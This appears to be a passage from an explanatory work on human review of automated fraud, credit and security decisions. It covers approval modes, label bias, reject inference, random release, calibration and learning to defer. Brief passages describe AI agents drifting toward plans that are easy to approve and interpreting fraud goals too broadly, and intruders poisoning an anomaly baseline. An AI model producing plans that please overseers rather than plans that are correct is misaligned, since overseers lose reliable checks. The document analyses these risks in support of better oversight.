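If a proposal takes effect when nobody answers it, the system is no longer in recommendation mode, and the person can only veto an automatic decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separate the two on their scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. If an EU lender's software refuses a loan because no employee answered within two days, no person took part in the refusal, and Article 22 of the GDPR very likely applies. In security, an attacker who knows what happens when time runs out could flood the queue with false alarms, so that the real one lapses or the software cuts off half the company.

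A proposal can also become outdated while it waits for approval. For example, a laptop may have gone to a different employee by the time somebody approves an action on it. The software should therefore check the situation again before it carries out an action that has waited for hours.

Finally, the organisation keeps a record of what the system proposed, which version was running, what evidence the reviewer saw, and what she did and why. The platform that Fatouros and colleagues propose for financial firms writes every input, tool call and confidence value to a log that nobody can alter afterwards. The record should show a lapsed proposal as lapsed, not rejected. Otherwise the system will look less accurate than it is, and anyone who later retrains it on reviewers' decisions will include rejections that no reviewer made. The Financial Stability Board recommends looking for patterns in the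 record, such as a reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes.

### Approving an action and approving a rule

An analyst knows what she is authorising when she approves the isolation of one laptop, but she will never see most of the actions that result from a rule she approves.

Rule approval makes sense where there are too many cases to review individually. Suppose a bank handles 20 million payments a day and has a rule that wrongly matches one honest payment in 10,000. The rule would stop about 2,000 honest payments a day. At five minutes per review, these false matches alone would occupy 22 people. An analyst can instead spend a day on the rule before it goes live. She can run it against last month's payments to see how many frauds and how many honest purchases it would have stopped, then let it only count matches for a week, which is shadow mode for a single rule.

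The drawback is that nobody considers the individual customer. An analyst looking at totals will not see that a declined payment came from a night nurse who always shops at three in the morning, which someone reviewing that payment might notice. Each of 300 rules may also stop only a few honest payments, and an analyst who examines them one at a time could approve them all without noticing how many customers they turn away together. Approvals should have an expiry date, because a rule keeps running after fraudsters have abandoned the method it was written to catch.

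Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) appears to be the unnamed bank in the Financial Stability Board's case of an agent that proposes fraud rules for analysts to approve. On 24 April, CommBank (2026) reported the same 80 million signals a day, the same three months of development and the same share of card fraud rules. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* calls the analysts' approval of every rule the most hands-on form of oversight the Board identifies. This description fits the oversight of the rules but not of the payments they act on.

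The Board credits the agent with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20%, but the bank credits its fraud detection technology, which it says "played a role". CommBank (2026) had already reported the same fall in a statement on 5 February, before it announced the agent, and attributed it to AI detection and the roughly 40,000 warnings it sends customers every day. The agent may have been running by then, since neither statement gives a starting date.

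Card fraud in Australia was also falling before that half-year. *Fraud Statistics Jul 24*, from the payments industry body AusPayNet, put it at 71.8 cents per $1,000 spent in the year to June 2025, down from 77.6 cents the year before. That fall of about 7% is much smaller than the bank's, but the two aren't properly comparable because the AusPayNet figures cover an earlier period and only cards.

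The agent's share of the rules measures how much it did. It contributed to "developing or updating" three quarters of the card fraud rules, and changing the threshold in an old rule would count as an update. Neither the bank nor the Board reports how many legitimate payments the rules stopped or how many proposals the analysts rejected. If the analysts rejected a third, they were probably catching real problems, but a rejection rate of zero would mean either that the agent was excellent or that the approval was a formality. A better test would apply each new rule to a random half of the bank's cards, then compare fraud losses and wrongly declined payments between the two halves.

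The missing figure for honest payments matters especially with an agent. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board, in its final guidance, warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent told to reduce fraud losses could propose declining every first purchase from a foreign shop, which would reduce fraud but also block honest payments by many people on holiday. Analysts can easily spot the problem if the proposal shows the honest payments the rule would have stopped, but they may miss it if they see only the frauds.

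### Measured results from security teams

Good evidence from working security teams is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers (2026)*, a survey of research on alert-sorting software, examined 87 main studies. Only nine used real alerts from working security teams or reported on a system in operation. Another 65 relied on public test data, and the remaining 13 on simulations or other limited evidence.

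*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials of a tool in recommendation mode, and it comes from Microsoft, which sells the tool. The agent ranks suspicious e-mails reported by employees by priority and gives analysts a verdict on each with an explanation. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute of work as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%.

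Random assignment makes it unlikely that the agent's users were simply better analysts. But one of the main causes of the gain was the ordering of the queue, which can raise the rate per minute without changing the final result. Suppose an analyst has 100 reported e-mails, 10 of them malicious, and needs a minute for each. In random order, she finds about two malicious ones in the first 20 minutes. If the agent puts the malicious ones at the top, she finds all 10 in that time. If she works through the whole queue, she finds 10 either way. Many teams never reach the end of their queue, and the ordering helps them most.

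The 77% is also hard to interpret without the control group's accuracy. If it means that the share of correct verdicts rose by 77%, the control group was right at most about 56% of the time, since no group can score above 100%. An agent has more room to improve the work of analysts who start that low than of a team that already gets most verdicts right. Bono also found that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious". Its verdicts of "harmless" matter at least as much, because an analyst who accepts a wrong one lets an attack through.

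*It is Not Yet Another Tool (2026)* describes a more gradual introduction of an AI assistant in a working security team. Researchers embedded in the team found that analysts repeatedly collected evidence from several systems, but that their decisions depended on knowledge of the organisation. They therefore built an assistant to gather the evidence and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst. The researchers first used it for their own alerts and revised it several times. When they trusted its output enough to close cases with it, they offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study. Use was voluntary, and the researchers told the analysts to treat the output as support for their decisions and not as authoritative. This was a sensible way to find faults early, but experienced volunteers are the people most likely to notice a bad recommendation. A team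 that requires new recruits to use the same assistant can't assume that they will notice as much.

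## How a system learns from reviewers and from outcomes

A system in recommendation mode records its reviewers' decisions. Weeks or months later, the organisation may also learn the outcome of a case. Developers can use either the decisions or the outcomes as labels, which supervised learning treats as the correct answers. However, reviewers are sometimes wrong, and refusing or blocking a case can prevent anyone from learning its outcome.

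### A decision today or an outcome later

A reviewer's decision about a payment is available within minutes, but outcomes take longer. An outcome may be a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after the customer disputes it), a loan default, or an intrusion that investigators confirm. Outcomes are usually closer to the truth, but they contain errors too. A customer may dispute a purchase that her son made with her card. Other customers rarely check their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes, so some frauds stay in the bank's records as honest payments. A borrower may default because she lost her job a year after the bank made a sensible loan.

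*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud. A large majority were blocked within a week to ten days.

No event confirms that a payment is honest, so banks label most honest payments only after a fixed period, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). If a bank trained a model on last week's payments and counted every payment without a complaint as honest, it would mislabel many of the newest frauds. Manapat describes leaving out the latest 60 days of data for this reason in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. However, the model then learns nothing about fraud methods invented during those 60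 days.

A bank can get around this by using both kinds of label. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one model on investigators' recent decisions and another on the older, delayed labels, then combines their weighted scores. If one model were trained on all the labels together, the few recent decisions would hardly affect the result. The payments after a fraud can also provide an early clue. In about 78% of the defrauded accounts in the 2022 measurements, the next two payments came within a day of the first fraud, long before most cards were blocked.

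Loan outcomes take longer to appear, since a borrower may default years after the decision. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for the true label a "blind period" and estimates that an organisation may need six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem with its model.

### A model that imitates its reviewers

A model trained on reviewers' decisions predicts what a reviewer would do, not whether a payment is fraudulent. Random mistakes, such as a tired reviewer occasionally refusing a legitimate payment, do limited damage because they contain no pattern to learn. With enough examples, the model can become more consistent than the reviewers. Mistakes that most reviewers share are worse because the model learns to repeat them. If most reviewers distrust purchases made at three in the morning, the model will consistently refuse legitimate purchases by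 people who work at night.

In the invented shadow-mode trial, the bank's 40 reviewers refused 300 of 3,600 flagged payments and released the other 3,300, of which customers later reported 50 as fraudulent. About 8% of the flagged payments, or roughly 300, are fraudulent, so the reviewers stopped about 250 frauds and refused about 50 payments from honest customers. About one in six of their "fraud" labels is wrong, compared with one in 66 of their "honest" labels.

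The bank can correct the labels on the 50 missed frauds when the complaints arrive, but it can't easily correct those on the 50 wrong refusals, because those payments never went through. Retraining on these labels therefore corrects for reviewers being too lenient but not for their being too suspicious, which pushes the next model towards refusing more payments. Research on fraud detection often ignores such labelling errors. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* calls it unrealistic to assume that investigators label every payment correctly.

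Reviewers' decisions have the advantage of being available for every reviewed case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studied a model for child maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which reports to investigate and learn the outcomes of only those. Its method combines the experts' decisions with the observed outcomes, relying on the experts where they are consistent. In simulations, the method beat the alternatives in every situation except one, which the paper identifies as its failure mode. The danger is that experts may agree because they all make the same mistake.

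The labels get worse if reviewers see the model's advice before they decide. Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing 100 honest payments. Reviewers would refuse 10 of them without seeing the advice, but they refuse 40 after seeing it because of automation bias. The next version trains on 40 wrong refusals instead of 10, and the previous version's advice caused 30 of them. The model's agreement with the reviewers on these payments also rises from 10% to 40%, which a careless manager could mistake for an improvement.

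*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loop for AI agents. If tired overseers approve fluent plans without checking them, and developers treat approval as success, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. This is a position paper that argues for the effect but does not measure it. One remedy it proposes is to have people record their own decision before they see the advice, but doing so in every case would use up much of the time the system saves. A bank could instead hide the advice in a random 5% of cases and compare those decisions with the rest to measure how much the advice changes reviewers' decisions.

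### Refused loans and blocked payments

A label that arrives late does less harm than one that the decision itself prevents from arriving. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay only makes the estimate of the model's accuracy out of date, as long as neither the model's decision nor the true answer affects which labels arrive or when. If the decision determines which labels arrive, the estimate is biased.

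A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and it rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

A model can therefore degrade the data used to train its successor. In Manapat's account, developers retrained a fraud model after a year with the same method and features and as much data, and it performed much worse. Criminals had adapted, but he doesn't think that explains such a large drop. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the training data for the second didn't show whether those payments were fraudulent.

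Suppose the old model blocked nearly every purchase made through a service that hides the buyer's location. It approved only a few with reassuring features, such as a delivery address the customer had used for years, and these were legitimate. A new model trained on those few may learn that purchases through the service are safe. If it replaces the old model, it will approve the frauds that the old one blocked.

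Differences between human decision-makers can help to evaluate a model even though the outcomes of refused applications are missing. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers, and one approves 900 out of 1,000 while the other approves 700. The lender knows how the lenient officer's 900 loans turned out, and has the model pick the 200 it would have refused as the riskiest. If 35 of the remaining 700 borrowers defaulted, compared with 50 of the stricter officer's 700, the model chose better than the stricter officer at the same approval rate.

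Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction. It works even if the officers noticed things about applicants that nobody recorded. But it gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused, and a lender whose software makes every decision has no lenient officer to start from. Without such a comparison, unrecorded information is a serious obstacle, and for some measures of performance *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can establish only a range of possible values.

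### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap by estimating whether the people they refused would have repaid, which they call reject inference. One common method, parcelling, groups applicants by score. Suppose 10% of the accepted applicants in one group defaulted. The lender might guess that the 200 people it refused in that group were somewhat riskier, and that 15% of them would have defaulted. It labels 30 of them as defaults and 170 as repaid, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

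Whether the lender should adjust the 10% at all depends on why it refused those people. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set out the two possibilities formally. Let *X* be the information the model has about an applicant, *y* whether she would default, and *a* whether the lender accepted her and so learned the outcome. The outcomes are "missing at random" if

P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*)

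A lender may assume that, among applicants with the same recorded information, those it refused would have defaulted as often as those it accepted. This is plausible if a known scorecard made every decision. The lender can then extrapolate from the applicants it accepted to those it refused, at least where it accepted some people with similar records.

If accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded data differ in risk, the refused applicants' outcomes are "missing not at random". This can happen when staff override the scorecard, for example because they know of a court judgment against the applicant that is not in its data. The people they refuse are then riskier than the scorecard predicts.

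If the lender's staff knew nothing beyond the recorded information, about 20 of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted. If they had spotted unrecorded signs of trouble, the number might have been 80. The lender cannot tell which from its own data, because the records would be the same in both cases. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that when outcomes are missing not at random, reject inference therefore rests entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test.

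Statisticians have a way around this, but it needs a characteristic that helps to predict default and played no part in the lender's decision. An earlier study of 9,780 applications to a German bank used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address. It estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker, who co-wrote that study, reanalysed it in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) and found that time at the current address hardly predicted default. The data were compatible with any figure from about 1.6 to 630,000, and Bücker does not claim that even those limits are reliable.

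None of the other recorded characteristics would have worked either. According to Bücker, a lender uses whatever helps to predict default, so a characteristic that is useful for the correction has normally influenced the decision already, which rules it out.

According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists credit reject inference with moderate gains, while others attribute any benefit to chance. The best test uses loans that a lender granted without regard to the score, but few lenders have such loans. Kreditech, a German lender that made small consumer loans, is an exception. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used 59,593 Kreditech applications, including about 2,000 from customers who had received a loan without scoring.

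Kozodoi and colleagues, most of whom had worked for the lender Monedo, used loans it had approved at random to test several ways of handling refused applicants. They measured the default rate among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%. The rate was 23.9% when refused applicants were left out of the training data. Labelling all refused applicants as defaults raised the rate to 31.4%, and parcelling made almost no difference. The team's own method, which labels only selected refused applicants, reduced it to 22.1%. This gain is real but small, and it was measured by the people who designed the method.

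The missing outcomes did more damage to the testing of models. In one simulation, a test on accepted loans predicted a default rate of 1.4% among new borrowers, but the true rate was 21%. A lender can get a better estimate by including the refused applicants in the test and using an existing score to generate many sets of plausible outcomes for them. On Monedo's loans, this reduced the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The method still relies on an assumption about the refused applicants, but in the simulations even a poor assumption worked better than leaving them out.

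### Releasing some blocked payments at random

A bank can replace much of this guesswork with evidence by releasing a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose its model flags 10,000 payments to block. The bank releases 5% of them, or 500, and waits two months for complaints. It finds that 150 were honest and 350 fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so about 3,000 of the 10,000 blocks would have been wrong. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% range is about 2,600 to 3,400.

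The bank can also estimate how much fraud the model catches. About 7,000 of the payments due to be blocked were fraudulent. If customers report another 1,000 frauds among the payments the model approved, the model caught about 7,000 of 8,000 frauds, or 88%. When the bank trains the next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20, so that payments the old model would have blocked make up roughly the right share of the training data.

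The price is the fraud in the other 350 released payments. At an average of £80 each, that comes to £28,000.

The probability of release need not be the same for every payment. If the bank releases payment *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the payment proves honest and 0 when it proves fraudulent, then

estimated number of wrong blocks = Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*

where the sum covers only the released payments. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. An honest payment with a release probability of 5% counts as 20 if the bank releases it and as zero otherwise. On average it counts as one, which is why the total comes out right.

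Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 payments are near the threshold and the bank releases 8% of them, or 480. It releases only 0.5% of the other 4,000, or 20. If 210 of the first group and two of the second are legitimate, the bank estimates that it wrongly blocked 210 × 12.5 + 2 × 200, or 3,025 payments. The bank has again released 500 payments, but this time only 288 were fraudulent.

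The saving makes the estimate less precise. Two payments account for 400 of the 3,025, and one more honest payment in the high-scoring group would have added another 200. Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day period. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of release carried a weight of 10,000, and the estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

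The bank also has to record each probability at the time, since it can't reliably reconstruct it later. It should treat repeated attempts by the same buyer as one case, because a thief may retry a declined card ten times in a row. It can then use the same data to compare any number of new models or thresholds without releasing more payments for each one.

The formula fails if some kinds of payment have no chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this problem is common when researchers apply weighting to ordinary decisions, because people never let through cases they think are obviously bad. A lender can estimate from its records how likely it was to accept each customer, but some of the weights may be huge. The bank in Bücker's study accepted only 6.5% of new customers, and one accepted applicant had to represent 307.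 After weighting, its 4,000 accepted loans gave only as much information as about 342 equally weighted ones, and even this assumed that outcomes were missing at random.

Random release also shows only how the model performed when the bank released the payments. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank cannot use the labels it has received so far to guarantee its current error rate unless it assumes something about how fast that rate can change. Without such an assumption, the same records are compatible with every current automatic decision being right or every one being wrong. More frequent checks give the bank more recent evidence, but in Deng's simulations on public data, heavy checking eventually added to the analysts' workload.

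### When random release is unacceptable

Random release is easiest to defend when each loss is small and the bank bears it. A bank should not release a payment that may cost a customer her savings, even if it expects to refund her later. It could restrict the experiment to payments under £100, but it would then learn nothing about larger ones. It must not release a payment that sanctions law requires it to stop.

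A loan that isn't repaid can hurt the borrower more than the lender, because the borrower may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record for years. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the payments. A lender could reasonably make small loans to some applicants who just missed its usual score but can afford the repayments. Giving large loans at random to people it expects to default would be wrong, even if the resulting data were very useful.

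Random release is hardest to justify in security, where the possible loss is far larger than a single payment. If a team left 5% of suspected intruders connected, one of them could copy the customer database or encrypt every server. The team can usually learn whether its suspicions were right without taking that risk, by isolating every suspicious laptop and thoroughly examining a random sample. It then weights the results as before, using the probability of examination instead of the probability of release. A bank can similarly phone a random sample of customers whose payments it blocked, although some won't answer.

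Another option is to borrow labels from similar cases. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a fraud detection system that used cases from a different risk band as a proxy for blocked payments. The system caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than a conventional model when it used the proxy labels, and 15 points more when it used the true ones. The proxy labels therefore improved the overall policy in this test, but the paper does not claim that they show whether any particular blocked payment was honest.

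### Learning an intrusion as normal

A security system that learns what is normal from a few weeks of unlabelled records works only if nothing harmful happened during those weeks.

Suppose a server normally sends out 1 gigabyte of data a day, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The system raises an alert when a day's total exceeds the average by three standard deviations, so the limit should be 1.6 gigabytes. But on 10 of the 30 days in the learning phase, an intruder copies an extra gigabyte a day. The average rises to 1.33 and the standard deviation to about 0.51, which puts the limit at about 2.9 gigabytes. If the intruder keeps copying a gigabyte at a time, the daily total of about 2 gigabytes will never cause an alert, although a system that had learned from clean data would have caught the first such day.

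An intruder who is active every day is even harder to notice, because the 2 gigabytes become the average. If the system also flags unusually low traffic, it may raise its first alert when the intruder leaves and traffic drops. Breaches often go unnoticed for months, so an intrusion could easily last through a month of learning.

Using the median instead of the average helps if the intruder is active on only a minority of days. Comparing the server with similar machines also helps, unless the intruder controls those too. The team should also search for known signs of attack before the learning phase and keep the recorded data afterwards. If the team later discovers an intrusion, it can remove the affected days and retrain the system.

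Analysts can contaminate the data after the learning phase too. If one of them mistakes an intruder's connection for a backup and closes the alert as harmless, a system that learns from closed alerts may stop reporting that connection.

An intruder can also gradually manipulate a system that keeps updating its baseline for normal activity. If the intruder increases a server's traffic by 10% a week, each step looks small, but traffic more than doubles in eight weeks. The team can catch this by keeping a copy of the original baseline and regularly comparing current traffic with it. If the difference is large, the team has to check for an innocent explanation, such as a new backup service, before accepting the higher level as normal.

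## Choosing which cases the system may decide alone

A bank with reliable labels can estimate how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. It then needs a rule for using this probability to decide whether to allow the payment, block it, or refer it to a reviewer. The simplest rule is to choose the action that would cost the least on average.

### The cost of allowing, blocking and referring

Suppose a wrong block costs the bank €50, a missed fraud costs €500 and a review costs €5, while correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs in euros are:

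- allow: 500*p*
- block: 50(1 − *p*)
- refer: 5

Allowing is cheaper than referring when 500*p* is less than 5, so the bank should allow payments with a fraud probability below 1%. Blocking is cheaper than referring when 50(1 − *p*) is less than 5, so it should block payments above 90%. Everything in between should go to the reviewer. If the bank had no reviewers, it would block everything above 9.1%, where allowing and blocking cost the same. About ten in eleven payments at that threshold are honest, but a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrong block.

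*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a system that declines to decide back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. When all errors cost the same, Chow's reject rule refers a case for review if the chance that the system's best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a missed fraud and a false alarm each cost €50 and a review costs €5, the system decides alone whenever it is at least 90% sure. If a missed fraud costs €500 instead, the system can clear a transaction alone only when the chance of fraud is at most 1%, rather than 10%.

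### Why a weaker reviewer justifies more automation

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments. The expected cost of a referral is now

5 + 0.2 × 500*p* + 0.05 × 50(1 − *p*) = 7.5 + 97.5*p*

Referral is the cheapest choice only between about 1.9% and 28.8%. The table shows the costs in euros at four probabilities.

| Probability of fraud | Allow | Block | Refer, perfect reviewer | Refer, fallible reviewer |
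|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7.50 | 49.25 | 5.00 | 8.96 |
| 5% | 25.00 | 47.50 | 5.00 | 12.38 |
| 20% | 100.00 | 40.00 | 5.00 | 27.00 |
| 50% | 250.00 | 25.00 | 5.00 | 56.25 |

The upper limit falls so far because the reviewer releases some of the frauds she sees. Out of 100 payments with a 50% probability of fraud, she lets through 10 frauds, which cost €5,000. Blocking all 100 would turn away 50 honest customers but cost only €2,500.

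A bank with weak reviewers should therefore automate more if it considers only cost. But it would then block payments with a 30% fraud probability without review, even though 70% of them are legitimate. The bank could instead improve the review by phoning the customer. Suppose this raises the cost of a review to €15 but reduces missed frauds to 5% and wrong blocks to 1%. The quick review is then cheapest for fraud probabilities between 1.9% and 11%, and the phone call is cheapest between 11% and 46%. The bank would no longer automatically block payments between 29% and 46%.

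The bank has to measure the reviewer's error rates on the kind of case it would refer to her, since the frauds that the model underrates may also be hard for her to recognise. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds, of which 200 are hard to recognise. The model gives a low risk score to 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, a total of 100. The reviewer misses 12.5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, a total of 200, or 20% of all the frauds. At these rates, she would miss 35% of the 100 frauds that the model underrated. Ghanem gives a general formula for such shared failures in software security, where one system writes code and another checks it.

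### What the sum leaves out

The law can rule out the cheapest action. An EU lender that saves money by refusing loans automatically must still qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The €50 in the example also covers only the bank's cost. When Bank of America froze the accounts of people on unemployment benefits, much of the harm fell on customers who couldn't pay their rent.

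Expected cost also treats a mistake the bank can undo the same as one it can't, if both are assigned the same cost. Someone has to set that cost, and a small error in it can have a large effect. If a missed fraud cost €5,000 and nothing else changed, the bank would automatically block every payment with a fraud probability above about 4%. At that threshold, it would turn away about 24 honest customers for each fraud it stopped. For payments that large, a wrong block probably costs the customer much more than €50.

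Finally, a review produces a label as well as a decision, but the sum includes only the review's €5 price. A bank that automates a range of scores stops receiving reviewers' labels for that range. Deng therefore proposes automating a range only if random audits indicate that its error rate is low enough, and leaving the other cases with reviewers. In simulated audits on three public datasets, which assumed constant error rates, this method allowed the system to decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases.

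Automation saved less work than one would expect from those figures, because reviewers also had to audit some of the automated cases. In total, they reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases in the three datasets. In the last, which consists of cryptocurrency transactions, they decided about 19% of cases themselves and audited another 24%.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The limits of 1.9% and 28.8% are useful only if the model is calibrated, so that about 2% of the payments it scores at 2% are fraudulent. Many models produce scores that rank payments well but are not probabilities. Because fraud is rare, for example, developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments. A score of 0.87 from such a model means the odds of fraud are 6.7 to 1 when half of all payments are fraudulent. If the true base rate is 0.1%, a payment with that score has only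 about a 0.7% chance of being fraudulent. A bank that treated the score as a probability would block the payment when it should allow it.

To check calibration, the bank groups past payments by score and compares the predicted number of frauds with the actual number. Here is an invented result for 100,000 foreign online payments:

| Average predicted probability | Payments | Predicted frauds | Actual frauds | Actual rate |
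|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80,000 | 400 | 420 | 0.5% |
| 3% | 15,000 | 450 | 150 | 1% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 35% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 610 | 61% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of payments in each group. Here it is only about 0.9 percentage points, but the bank still handles two of the four groups wrongly. It refers payments scored at 3%, which it should allow because their true rate is 1%, and payments scored at 20%, which it should block. Together these mistakes cost about €89,000. The bank should therefore check calibration near the limits where its decision changes, and not rely on the average.

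Alves and colleagues report calibration errors between 1.1 and 4.8 percentage points for their fraud model, after weighting cases by cost. An error of 4.8 points might be tolerable when the limit is 29%, but it would make a limit of 1.9% meaningless.

The bank can recalibrate the model by replacing each score with the fraud rate it observed among payments with that score. To do this, it needs outcomes for payments it would normally block, which the randomly released sample also provides. The bank has to repeat the recalibration, because a model calibrated in spring will understate the risk if fraud doubles by autumn.

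Overconfident scores can do serious damage when software acts on them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and added random noise to a model's fraud scores. With the most noise, a large number of payments received the maximum score. A rule that blocked the highest-scoring payments then refused about 423,000 honest ones, compared with roughly 400 under normal conditions. The fraud losses and the harm from wrong blocks together came to 7.8 times the value of the fraud at stake, so the simulated banks would have done better to block nothing.

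An agent built on a language model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 95% sure this login is malicious", but it generates that statement the same way as the rest of its answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that the models of the time tended to be overconfident when asked for a percentage, although more capable ones did better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute part of the problem to tests that reward a lucky guess but give nothing for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model how heavily a wrong answer is penalized, so that it can weigh the risk of an error against abstaining, as in Chow's rule.

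Neither paper shows how closely a current model's confidence in its verdicts on fraud or intrusions matches its accuracy. A security team can measure this by checking 1,000 alerts for which its agent reported 95% confidence. If the agent was right about 850 of them, the team should treat "95%" as 85%. It should repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule considers how sure the model is, but not whether the reviewer would do any better. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, a method that trains the system to make that comparison. If all errors cost the same and a review is free, the system refers a case with the recorded information *x* when

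P(reviewer is right | *x*) > P(model is right | *x*)

Referring a case that the model can't classify confidently gains nothing if the reviewer can't judge it either. In their simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, which leave traces on the device, but only 55% of scams in which the customer sends the money herself. Suppose a suspected takeover and a suspected scam each have a 25% probability of fraud. With those rates and the euro costs from the example, blocking either payment would cost €37.50. Referring the suspected takeover would cost about €26, so a reviewer should see it, but referring the suspected scam would cost about €63, so the software should block it. A bank that gave reviewers more time to talk to scam victims might get a different answer.

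Some versions train the model and the referral rule together and don't penalise the model for errors on cases it hands over, so it can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues consider this unsuitable for real use, because if analysts were away, the model would have to decide the cases it handles worst. They train the two parts separately. Their method also needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case, a record few banks would have.

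Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested their method on artificial bank account applications generated from real ones, with nine simulated analysts. The method reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%. In one setting, with the cost of a missed fraud set to 1, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts when the model decided everything, 4.0 when the alerts were distributed at random and 3.4 with the new method. But when a wrong refusal cost far less than a missed fraud, the method did no better than random distribution in one of two tests, and it could not reliably predict which analysts would be right.

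The experiment gave the model and each analyst roughly equal shares of the alerts, so people always decided about nine tenths of them. The 8.4% is therefore evidence about which person should get which alert, but it is little evidence about how many alerts a bank should automate.

Matching cases to analysts well can also mislead managers about how well each analyst performs. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply data for retraining.

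More recent work allows for changes in a reviewer's accuracy during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person who improves during the first few cases and then tires. In one of its examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The system takes into account how many cases it has already sent the reviewer. In the payment example, if the reviewer's miss rate doubled to 40% by late afternoon, the range worth referring would shrink to between 2.5% and 17%.

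The system beat methods that ignore fatigue, but the tests used image classification and simulated people whose fatigue followed the researchers' own curves. How much real fraud analysts tire, and how often they make mistakes even when rested, has to be measured.

### When there are too few reviewers

Even a perfect referral rule can send people more work than they can do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one analyst is better than all her colleagues, ordinary learning to defer sends her every case. Ideally, she would get only the hardest cases, which her colleagues are most likely to get wrong. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a fraud dataset for testing such methods, still found none that respected each analyst's individual limit. Alves and colleagues added these limits in software that considers a whole batch of alerts at once and looks for the best overall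 allocation, given how many each analyst can handle that day.

A bank can get much of the benefit by assigning a higher cost to each review. If the queue is full, reviewing one payment means neglecting another, so a review costs more than €5. The bank can raise the assigned cost until the number of referrals matches the number its staff can review. Adding €15, for example, narrows the range worth referring from 1.9–28.8% to 5.6–18.6%.

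Reviewers should start with payments that have about a 9% probability of fraud, because that is where the software's best decision costs the most. Compared with allowing the payment, referring it saves about €29 at 9% but only about €0.55 at 2%. Above 9% the saving falls because automatic blocking becomes cheaper. Starting with the highest scores makes sense only if the software isn't allowed to block payments itself.

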